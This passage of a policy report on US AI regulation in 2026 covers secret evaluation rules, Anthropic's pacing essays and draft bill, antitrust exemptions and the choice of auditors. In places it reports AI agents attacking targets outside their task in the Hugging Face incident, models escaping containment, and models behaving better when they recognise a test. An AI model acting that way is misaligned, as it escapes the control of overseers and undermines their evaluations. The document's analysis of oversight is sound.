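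Protect Democracy asked the agencies to respond quickly because each new model could go through the review before the public knew the rules. On 17 August, the Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources", according to the group's declaration (Protect Democracy, 2026). The group sued on 1 September and asked the court to order faster disclosure.

Within two weeks Protect Democracy had 132 pages, but officials had blacked out almost everything in them. Gary Marcus, the scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, described the pages in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). They showed that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy said that it would continue the case and expected to agree a timetable for further releases.

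If the agencies have to defend their redactions in court, the reasons they give could help show whose information they are protecting. Citing the exemption for confidential commercial information would suggest that some of the material came from companies, while citing the one for internal deliberations would suggest that officials were protecting their own discussions. Neither would show who first wanted the framework withheld.

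The White House had apparently still not published the framework in early December, four months after the meeting. It was more open about a separate voluntary accord that companies had signed in September. After a meeting on 3 December, it announced several deadlines under that accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

### CAISI in November

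By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it still had no permanent head. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre as well.

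Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing its research. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that a closer connection to the president might bring the centre more money and attention. Without published reports, outsiders would have trouble detecting whether findings had been altered or suppressed.

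The centre receives $10 million a year. Its British counterpart's budget is about eight times as large according to the Associated Press, and almost six times as large according to Transformer.

The documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. This may reflect the difference in money and staff. CAISI may also have found flaws and reported them privately.

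By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A better-funded testing centre would make it harder for a developer to overwhelm officials with its expertise. It could also benefit OpenAI, which would rather deal with a competent civilian agency than receive a sudden order like the one Anthropic got.

### Who wanted the secrecy

The decisions to withhold information, as far as anyone has traced them, came from the White House and security officials.

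| What the public cannot see | Who withheld it | What companies are known to have asked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests and threshold for covered models | Trump's order made the process classified | No known request |
| Text of the framework | White House officials, who say it is unclassified | No known request; companies at the August meeting reportedly agreed to the arrangement |
| CAISI's evaluations since June | Cairncross and other officials, according to unnamed sources | OpenAI asked for more support for CAISI |
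| Names of Mythos 5's first trusted partners | Government agencies that chose them | No known request |
| Technical details of submitted models | The order calls for confidentiality and non-disclosure terms | No known request, but an obvious commercial interest |

The table's last row is the most likely place to find a company's influence. Developers would probably not submit an unreleased model without protection for their trade secrets, and their lawyers may well have asked for that protection. But the government can promise not to reveal how a model works and still publish the rules for reviewing it.

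Lobbying reports do not show what the companies asked for, so evidence of private requests could change this assessment. In 2025, Anthropic requested classified channels for intelligence about threats, not for the rules of testing. The companies at the August meeting seem to have accepted the secrecy without much public protest. They may have been cautious because the government had taken two of Anthropic's models off the market less than two months earlier.

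On this evidence, the secrecy does not meet the test for regulatory capture. It plausibly harms the public, but no company is known to have done anything intended to cause that harm. The government had its own reasons for secrecy, including rivalry between offices, a wish to keep its options open and real concerns about hacking.

### How secrecy can favour companies that did not request it

A company can benefit from a secret rule by being one of the few that have read it. Suppose two developers each finish a model on 1 March. The first knows roughly where the threshold is, submits its model that day and can release it to partners on 31 March. The second learns only on 1 April, as it prepares to launch, that officials consider its model covered. If it then agrees to a full review, it has to wait until 1 May, losing a month because it didn't know about the threshold, even though the same rule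 applied to both companies.

Classification adds to the problem. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but reading a classified assessment requires a security clearance. A large developer that already works for the Pentagon will have employees with clearances, while a start-up may have no cleared employees and could wait months for clearances.

The choice of trusted partners can also favour companies that officials already know, giving them the kind of head start that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners. Protect Democracy points out that competitors lack the partners' information and that independent software developers have no visible way to apply. According to De Mooy, relationships count for more when a process depends on officials' discretion than when it has published criteria. OpenAI and Google have lobbyists who can call the White House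 with a question, but a company with 20 employees probably does not.

These advantages matter most against challengers close to the frontier. A firm with a much weaker model has nothing to submit, and open-weight models appear to be exempt, so some challengers avoid the review. The effect is therefore probably smaller than that of a licence, though nobody has measured it.

Secrecy can also hurt the companies involved. It lets officials make a separate bargain with each company, and a company in dispute with the administration has little to appeal to, because it has no public rules with which to show that officials have treated it worse than a rival. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and of punishing AI developers that refused some uses of their technology.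 Even Anthropic, one of the largest developers in the world, had only ninety minutes to respond to the June directive.

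## Anthropic's draft bill and the proposal to slow development by agreement

Anthropic's proposals for a federal law are much better documented than developers' requests for the federal testing framework, which few people outside the government know. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published two essays in the autumn of 2026. Between their publication, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. The essays called for slower development, partly through agreements between competitors that might be illegal today. The draft bill would have let the government stop a dangerous model under narrow conditions and would have overridden some state laws.

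### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged frontier developers, including his own company, to improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to help build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had sped up drastically since about that summer. The attack on Hugging Face in July also alarmed him, because OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task. He worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

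Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would take longer to make each model safe and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. It does not mean halting training. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, so he expected an extra year or two of research to greatly reduce the risk.

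Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the computing power they used, the design of their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. He conceded that some of this would need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law.

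Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* reported that Sam Altman endorsed the idea the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. OpenAI had published its own legislative blueprint in June and called for mandatory national rules earlier in September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes an unimpressed President Trump asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Stigler would probably have answered that firms often ask for regulation but seldom for the kind that ruins them. Amodei wrote that a coordinated strategy would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

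### Why competitors may not simply agree

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds outright, including price-fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. If a court condemned the agreement outright, a safety justification would probably not make it legal.

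The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from bidding against one another on price, claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, and that anyone who thought it unsafe in a particular trade should take the argument to Congress.

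In Holland & Knight's view, an existing statute on joint research gives AI developers only partial protection from antitrust law. They would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable, but that would not by itself slow development. Competitors may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law does not reach joint petitions to government. The companies would therefore need an exemption to slow down by agreement among themselves, but not to follow a limit imposed by Congress.

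### What the proposed exemption would allow

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican from Indiana, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, had introduced a bill with such an exemption on 23 July, seven weeks before the essay. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Banks's office, presents it as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Schiff's office, stresses the copying of American models by distillation and announces a companion bill in the House.

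The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include theft by a hostile country, help with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and self-improvement that makes any of these substantially more likely.

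Suppose three developers agreed to train no model above a certain size for six months because they feared losing control of it. They would not need permission, but they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. If a customer or competitor sued, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served any other purpose. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop the agreement by showing that it was likely to increase AI risks overall, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

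The burden of proof is a real safeguard, because companies seldom act for a single purpose. Other parts of the bill are looser. It sets no maximum length for an agreement and does not require the members to consult smaller developers. The clause on sharing information expressly rules out price-fixing, market-sharing and boycotts, but the clause on agreed delays does not. A deal to fix prices would presumably still fail the test of purpose, but a boycott of a developer that the members considered unsafe might pass it.

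The bill would keep the notices from the public by exempting them from the Freedom of Information Act and giving officials no discretion to release them. This wording closely follows a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. The bill also borrows several definitions from that law, so its drafters may simply have copied the secrecy provision too. No public record shows that a company asked for it. Some notices may deserve protection, but a competitor that doesn't know about an agreement can hardly sue over it.

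Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the waiver Amodei wanted as narrow, and OpenAI's lobbying report for that quarter mentions only antitrust protection for sharing information, so the companies may have wanted different things. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, so the idea had support in Congress before the essay made it well known.

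### Cartel or safety measure

The Trump administration's phrase "moat-digging" reflects an old suspicion about competitors who agree to restrain themselves. An example with invented numbers shows the economic basis for that suspicion. Two developers share a market worth $40 billion a year, and each must decide whether to spend $10 billion on a better model. If they make the same choice, they split the revenue equally. If only one builds the better model, it takes $35 billion of the revenue. The table gives their profits.

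| | B builds | B waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A builds | A $10 billion, B $10 billion | A $25 billion, B $5 billion |
| A waits | A $5 billion, B $25 billion | A $20 billion, B $20 billion |

Each developer earns more by building a new model, whatever the other does, so without an agreement both build and each earns $10 billion. If they agree to wait, each earns $20 billion. Their customers still pay $40 billion but get last year's model. This cartel benefits its members by saving them the cost of competing with each other, rather than by cutting production to raise the price, as an oil or steel cartel does.

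An agreement can also protect its members' lead. A third developer that is six months behind catches up unless the limit binds it too. The two leaders therefore have a commercial reason to want the limit extended to challengers. They would also have a safety reason, because a challenger's model could be as dangerous as their own once it caught up. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks.

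The reply to this objection is in the same table. If A alone waits, its profit falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, but B builds the dangerous model anyway, so no one is much safer. Just Security, a national-security law site, calls this a collective-action problem. It describes fear of antitrust law as a central reason developers do not work together on it, though it grants that commercial pressure and personal rivalries matter too.

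A developer can slow down alone for a few weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, and Anthropic said in November that it had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither company lost its place at the frontier as a result. But Amodei wanted a delay of a year or two, and a company that waited that long while its competitors carried on would probably be left with little influence over how anyone built AI.

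The developers in the example would also be tempted to cheat, since each could raise its profit from $20 billion to $25 billion by secretly building while the other waited. Amodei wants embedded evaluators partly because they could verify that companies were keeping their promises. Such evaluators would be just as useful to a cartel, whose members also need to detect cheating. Whether an agreement protects the public depends on its terms: which models it covers, how long it lasts, whether challengers can catch up, and whether someone without a stake in the companies' profits decides when it ends. The Banks–Schiff bill lets the companies decide nearly all of these terms.

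### The bill that Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had been pitching its own draft of a federal AI safety law. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed this. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays Politico's account, says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

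The figures had already appeared in California's SB 53 and, according to Roll Call (2026), in the House draft of June. Those texts use them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and describe, whereas Anthropic's draft made them a condition for government action and added that the risk must be imminent. A threshold that is reasonable for deciding what belongs in a safety plan may be too high for deciding when to intervene, because officials will rarely be able to show in advance how many people a model is about to hurt.

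Under the draft, Commerce Department officials who thought a model met the threshold would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to suspend it. The draft barred every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. If the draft had been law in June and had applied to export controls, officials would have needed a judge's order for the directive that took Anthropic's models offline.

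Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess each developer periodically and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that developers would have to set up safety frameworks, publish a transparency report on each new model, protect whistleblowers, and report critical incidents to the department. The draft would override state rules on public risk disclosure, outside audits, and incident reports, the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act.

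Under Anthropic's draft, developers would mostly have written their own detailed standards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said officials' power to make further rules was "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and "almost nonexistent" in Anthropic's draft. The draft's approach is consistent with the company's 2024 objections to SB 1047.

### How the draft compared with Anthropic's public position

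In June the company had published a policy framework that was stricter than the draft bill in several respects. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed overriding state law unless Congress enacted something at least as strong as the framework. According to The Decoder, the framework would have required each developer to hire an independent evaluator, with a rating and assignment system to keep developers from picking the most lenient one. The draft had no solution to that problem. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei also wanted mandatory testing for the risks of automated AI research. The draft did not list those risks among the grounds for blocking a model.

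A company spokesperson nonetheless said that the draft represented the framework's proposals. This is broadly true, since both included testing, independent evaluation, transparency and some power to block a model. But they differed in who could use that power and how hard it would be to use, details that public summaries tend to omit.

### The reaction

AI safety campaigners, who had often been Anthropic's allies, were the angriest. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a critic who read the draft that weekend, called it "astonishingly bad". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, said the bill would arguably make it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than under existing law. The blogger Zvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act on transparency but weaker on enforcement,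 with more preemption. He accused Anthropic of fearing enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules against anyone.

Bullock was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though he agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns. He preferred it on some points, such as employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. He also suggested a motive other than profit, since someone who took safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. Anthropic had already experienced a hostile administration, which had barred it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export-control directive.

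Zvi replied that officials must be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier models cannot be undone. Both concerns are sound, and a law could largely address both by letting officials issue an emergency order that expires within days unless a judge confirms it.

Critics on the right also objected to the wider programme. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a conservative commentary, argued that the company wanted rules that would depend on evaluators funded or controlled by its own investors and associates, and quoted a parody of the essay's title, "We Must Regulate My Competition". PYMNTS reported that some smaller technology companies had a similar worry about the antitrust waiver. Anthropic's connections with evaluators are a good reason to care about who chooses them, but they don't show that any evaluator has hidden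 a finding. The theory that Anthropic wants to keep out competitors also explains the waiver better than it explains the draft bill, whose most contested clauses protected developers from the government and did nothing to keep out new developers.

### Cimino's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, responded within days. In his statement, which Zvi quotes at length, he said that the company had shared the draft with a small number of congressional offices to get early comments, and that it did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He dealt with the main complaints one by one:

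- On preemption, he said the draft left states their laws on children, whistleblowers and liability. Anthropic would make it clearer that they could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.
- On blocking, he defended the judge's role as a guard against abuse but agreed that the bar must not be so high that officials could never use the power.
- On the thresholds, he said Anthropic had taken them from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.
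- On the summer's incidents, he said the draft already let a court halt a model's internal use and required a report when a model broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

The last point answers Zvi's criticism that an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would trigger nothing under the draft. According to Cimino, the developer would have to report it. Such an incident probably still would not have justified blocking the model.

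Cimino also said that the draft would not replace the government's national-security powers or export controls. This is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on suspensions by other agencies. Both might be true if the draft distinguished between restricting a model's export and suspending the model altogether, but in June an export restriction led to a suspension.

He said openly that some members of Congress would not support a safety law that left the states free to add their own, so Anthropic thought it had to offer some preemption. Zvi answered that the company was making this concession just as the Republicans looked likely to lose the House and perhaps the Senate. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company would rewrite part of the draft.

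### The November principles

Democrats won both houses of Congress two weeks later. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the party would take control in January.

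Developers would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release. They would disclose serious incidents to the public but could share the most sensitive material only with evaluators or regulators. This fairly narrow secrecy rule is one of the few in the field that can be traced directly to a company's chief executive. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing.

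| Issue | June framework | October draft | November essay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a model | Government can block risky models | Commerce Department must persuade a judge that the risk is imminent and above the threshold | Government can block release, training or internal use, through a defined procedure |
| State laws | Override only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States free to go further in most areas |
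| AI that helps build AI | Mandatory testing for the risk | Not among the grounds for blocking a model | Possible wait of 60 to 90 days |

The essay also said that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, which fits Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability bill. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi strongly agreed on liability and preemption but doubted that mandatory risk assessments would achieve much. He saw Anthropic's decision to write a separate document to comply with SB 53, alongside its own safety policy, as evidence that a developer might prepare one report for the law and another for its real decisions.

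A waiting period would probably hurt the leading developers most if it applied only to models at the frontier. While a leader waited 90 days to use its new model in research, a challenger could keep working with older ones and narrow the gap. Under a fixed capability threshold, the challenger would also have to wait once its models reached that level. The effect on competition therefore depends on which rule applies, and Amodei's outline does not specify this.

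Common Dreams judged Amodei's proposals more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. It also quoted Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei still rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build such AI first and that developers can build it safely.

### Applying the capture test

A draft that Congress has not passed cannot meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because policy has not shifted. It can still be useful evidence later, because it gives researchers the company's own wording in advance. They usually have to reconstruct a company's request from letters and leaks after a law has passed.

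Anyone judging whether the draft served the public interest would need to choose a measure of that interest. The draft would have added duties for developers, since existing federal law requires none of the testing it described, but it was weaker on enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's June framework may be the fairest measure, since the company chose it, and the draft fell short of it on the selection of evaluators and arguably on preemption.

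Anthropic clearly intended its draft to influence the law. Whether it intended to move the law away from the public interest is much less clear, because requiring a judge's approval would protect the company from an arbitrary shutdown and the public from a politically motivated one. If a later statute allowed only a judge to suspend a model and gave officials little power to write standards, the draft would be good evidence that Anthropic had helped bring about those provisions. Preemption of state audit and disclosure rules would be weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the FRONTIER Act had already proposed it in July.

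The antitrust exemption raises the more familiar worry that incumbents could shut out rivals. If Congress passed it, the bill would keep the notices to the Justice Department secret, even though they would be the best record of what the companies had agreed to and why.

Between October and November, Anthropic's public position moved towards its critics. The criticism may have persuaded the company, or the election may have removed its reason to offer Republicans a compromise. If it is published, the next text its lobbyists give Congress should be more informative than either essay.

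## The White House accord and the choice of auditors

While Congress was still considering audit bills, six companies promised to let outsiders check their work. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

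### What the companies promised

The accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any problems;
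- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The signatories said only that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method. In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

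The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development.

At a follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. According to the White House statement carried by CNA, they will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, and they committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by that date. The auditors are due a month before the standards, so at first they may have to judge each company's controls against standards the company wrote itself.

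The accord could weaken regulation if Congress accepted it as a substitute for mandatory audits. That had not happened by early December, and at least one signatory was asking for more. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that he had told a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act that the company supported the act's provision for outside verification, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

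### When a company pays its own auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits risks losing the work if it reports bad news. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. In 2000 Andersen earned about $27 million from consulting and other non-audit work for Enron, slightly more than it earned from the audit.

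Andersen's failure shows that the conflict can be disastrous but not how often it distorts an audit. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues provided better evidence in 2013 with an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

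The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It also relied on a quantity that a second team could remeasure, which AI evaluators often lack. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less reliable as evaluators move from testing single models to testing groups of agents. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, so two evaluators can disagree about it without either being corrupt.

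Financial regulation has used milder remedies. After Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also created a board, funded mainly by fees on listed companies, that registers auditors, inspects their work and can punish them. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the directors' audit committee, rather than management, must hire them. The AI accord has a similar committee but no comparable body to inspect the auditors.

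Bond issuers also usually pay the agencies that rate their bonds. After the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed, the Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never adopted it.

An industry can also set up its own shared inspection service. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal brewery explosion in 1865. It grew into the TÜV inspection system, which now also checks cars and medical devices. The boiler owners had a strong reason to want honest inspections because a faulty boiler could destroy their own factories. An AI developer may bear a much smaller share of the harm its model causes.

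### California's two laws and the Illinois audits

In September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The framework follows a 2025 idea from the non-profit Fathom. The government would license private organisations to test whether developers met safety criteria, and developers would hire them through a market. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

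An evaluator that could lose its licence has a reason not to be too lenient, but it still has a conflict of interest if developers can choose and pay their own evaluator from among the licensed organisations. An early version of SB 813 would also have given developers some protection in lawsuits if an approved body had certified them. That protection would make lenient certifiers more attractive to developers, so the state would have to supervise certifiers closely.

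As proposed in 2025, AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out any audit that state law demanded, and let anyone report an auditor's misconduct to that agency. A register helps the public find out who is auditing and whether others have complained, but it cannot make an auditor independent of a client.

Illinois's SB 315 instead requires developers to undergo annual safety audits from 2028. Under such a law, a developer cannot avoid scrutiny by declining to hire an auditor, as it can under the accord. But requiring audits does little good if the developer can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year. California's licensing and registration could supply part of what an audit requirement needs, but SB 53 lost its own audit requirement before Newsom signed it.

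Neither CNBC nor Crowell & Moring says who must pay the auditors under the three signed laws or who may read a full audit report. These terms would affect regulatory capture more than the number of audits would. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, could preempt the Illinois requirement before the first audit.

Anthropic endorsed both California bills in August. OpenAI endorsed them the day Newsom signed them, too late for the endorsement to influence their text, although the company could have made private requests earlier. Lehane wrote that the company would prefer federal requirements but that California could help in their absence.

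Evaluators, like developers, have a commercial interest in audit laws. Freedman expects an "influx of capital" into evaluation. Fathom helped draft the FRONTIER Act's provisions on verification organisations. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. Strict licensing could benefit established evaluators in the way Stigler described, by keeping newcomers out of auditing. Legislatures might then face lobbying for expensive audits as well as for weak ones.

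### What Anthropic agreed with Accenture

Amodei had promised embedded evaluators in September. He wanted them to check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished models themselves. He cited the precedent of supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Those supervisors, however, work for a public authority, and a bank cannot dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

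Anthropic appointed its first evaluator six days after the essay. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic said many details were still undecided, including what embedded evaluators should be able to see and how they should report.

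The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but neither company announced such a payment. Anthropic said only that each company planned to spend at least $1 billion developing this kind of evaluation over that period. Accenture described the money more loosely as investment in AI safety. Each company could spend most of its money on its own staff, and neither announced the fee for the evaluations.

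ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work for now, but would prefer pooled or government funding in the long run. The arrangement is not exclusive, so Accenture can work for other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

With annual revenue of about $70 billion, Accenture does not need Anthropic's fees to survive. Even the claimed $1 billion would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of that revenue. Accenture's other work with Anthropic is a better reason for concern. NPR found that Accenture works with a different part of Anthropic to promote the developer's AI tools to companies, and that the press releases announcing the evaluations did not address the potential conflict. A damaging report on Claude could make those tools harder to sell. The conflict resembles Andersen's, although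 there is no evidence that it has affected Accenture's findings.

### How independent is METR?

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, does not charge developers for its assessments, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Anthropic was discussing a trial in which METR and other non-profits would use their own money.

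METR acknowledged in a disclosure quoted by NPR that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". A developer could put pressure on METR by ending that access, even if it pays METR nothing.

The American Conservative also says that METR receives some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. His job and marriage are public knowledge, but the article gives no amount or date for a grant to METR and does not show that he had any say in one. A grant, if there was one, would be a much weaker connection to Anthropic than a fee from the company. The names of the donors behind the $71 million would be better evidence of who could influence METR.

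There is stronger evidence that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack together, and OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two organizations also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from the company. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed and that they stood by the findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

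Their concern was reasonable, since a harsh report could leave the public with no report after the next incident. The same concern can also lead an evaluator to soften its work even when no one has paid or threatened it. A law guaranteeing access would remove much of this pressure, but a common fund would not.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations on narrower terms, which the blogger Zvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

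| Assessor | Subject | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; free discussion only with approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only internally |
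| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Zvi considers the four organisations good choices but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Amodei had put that check first among an embedded evaluator's tasks. Goodfire's work for OpenAI sounds more like technical help than an audit, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

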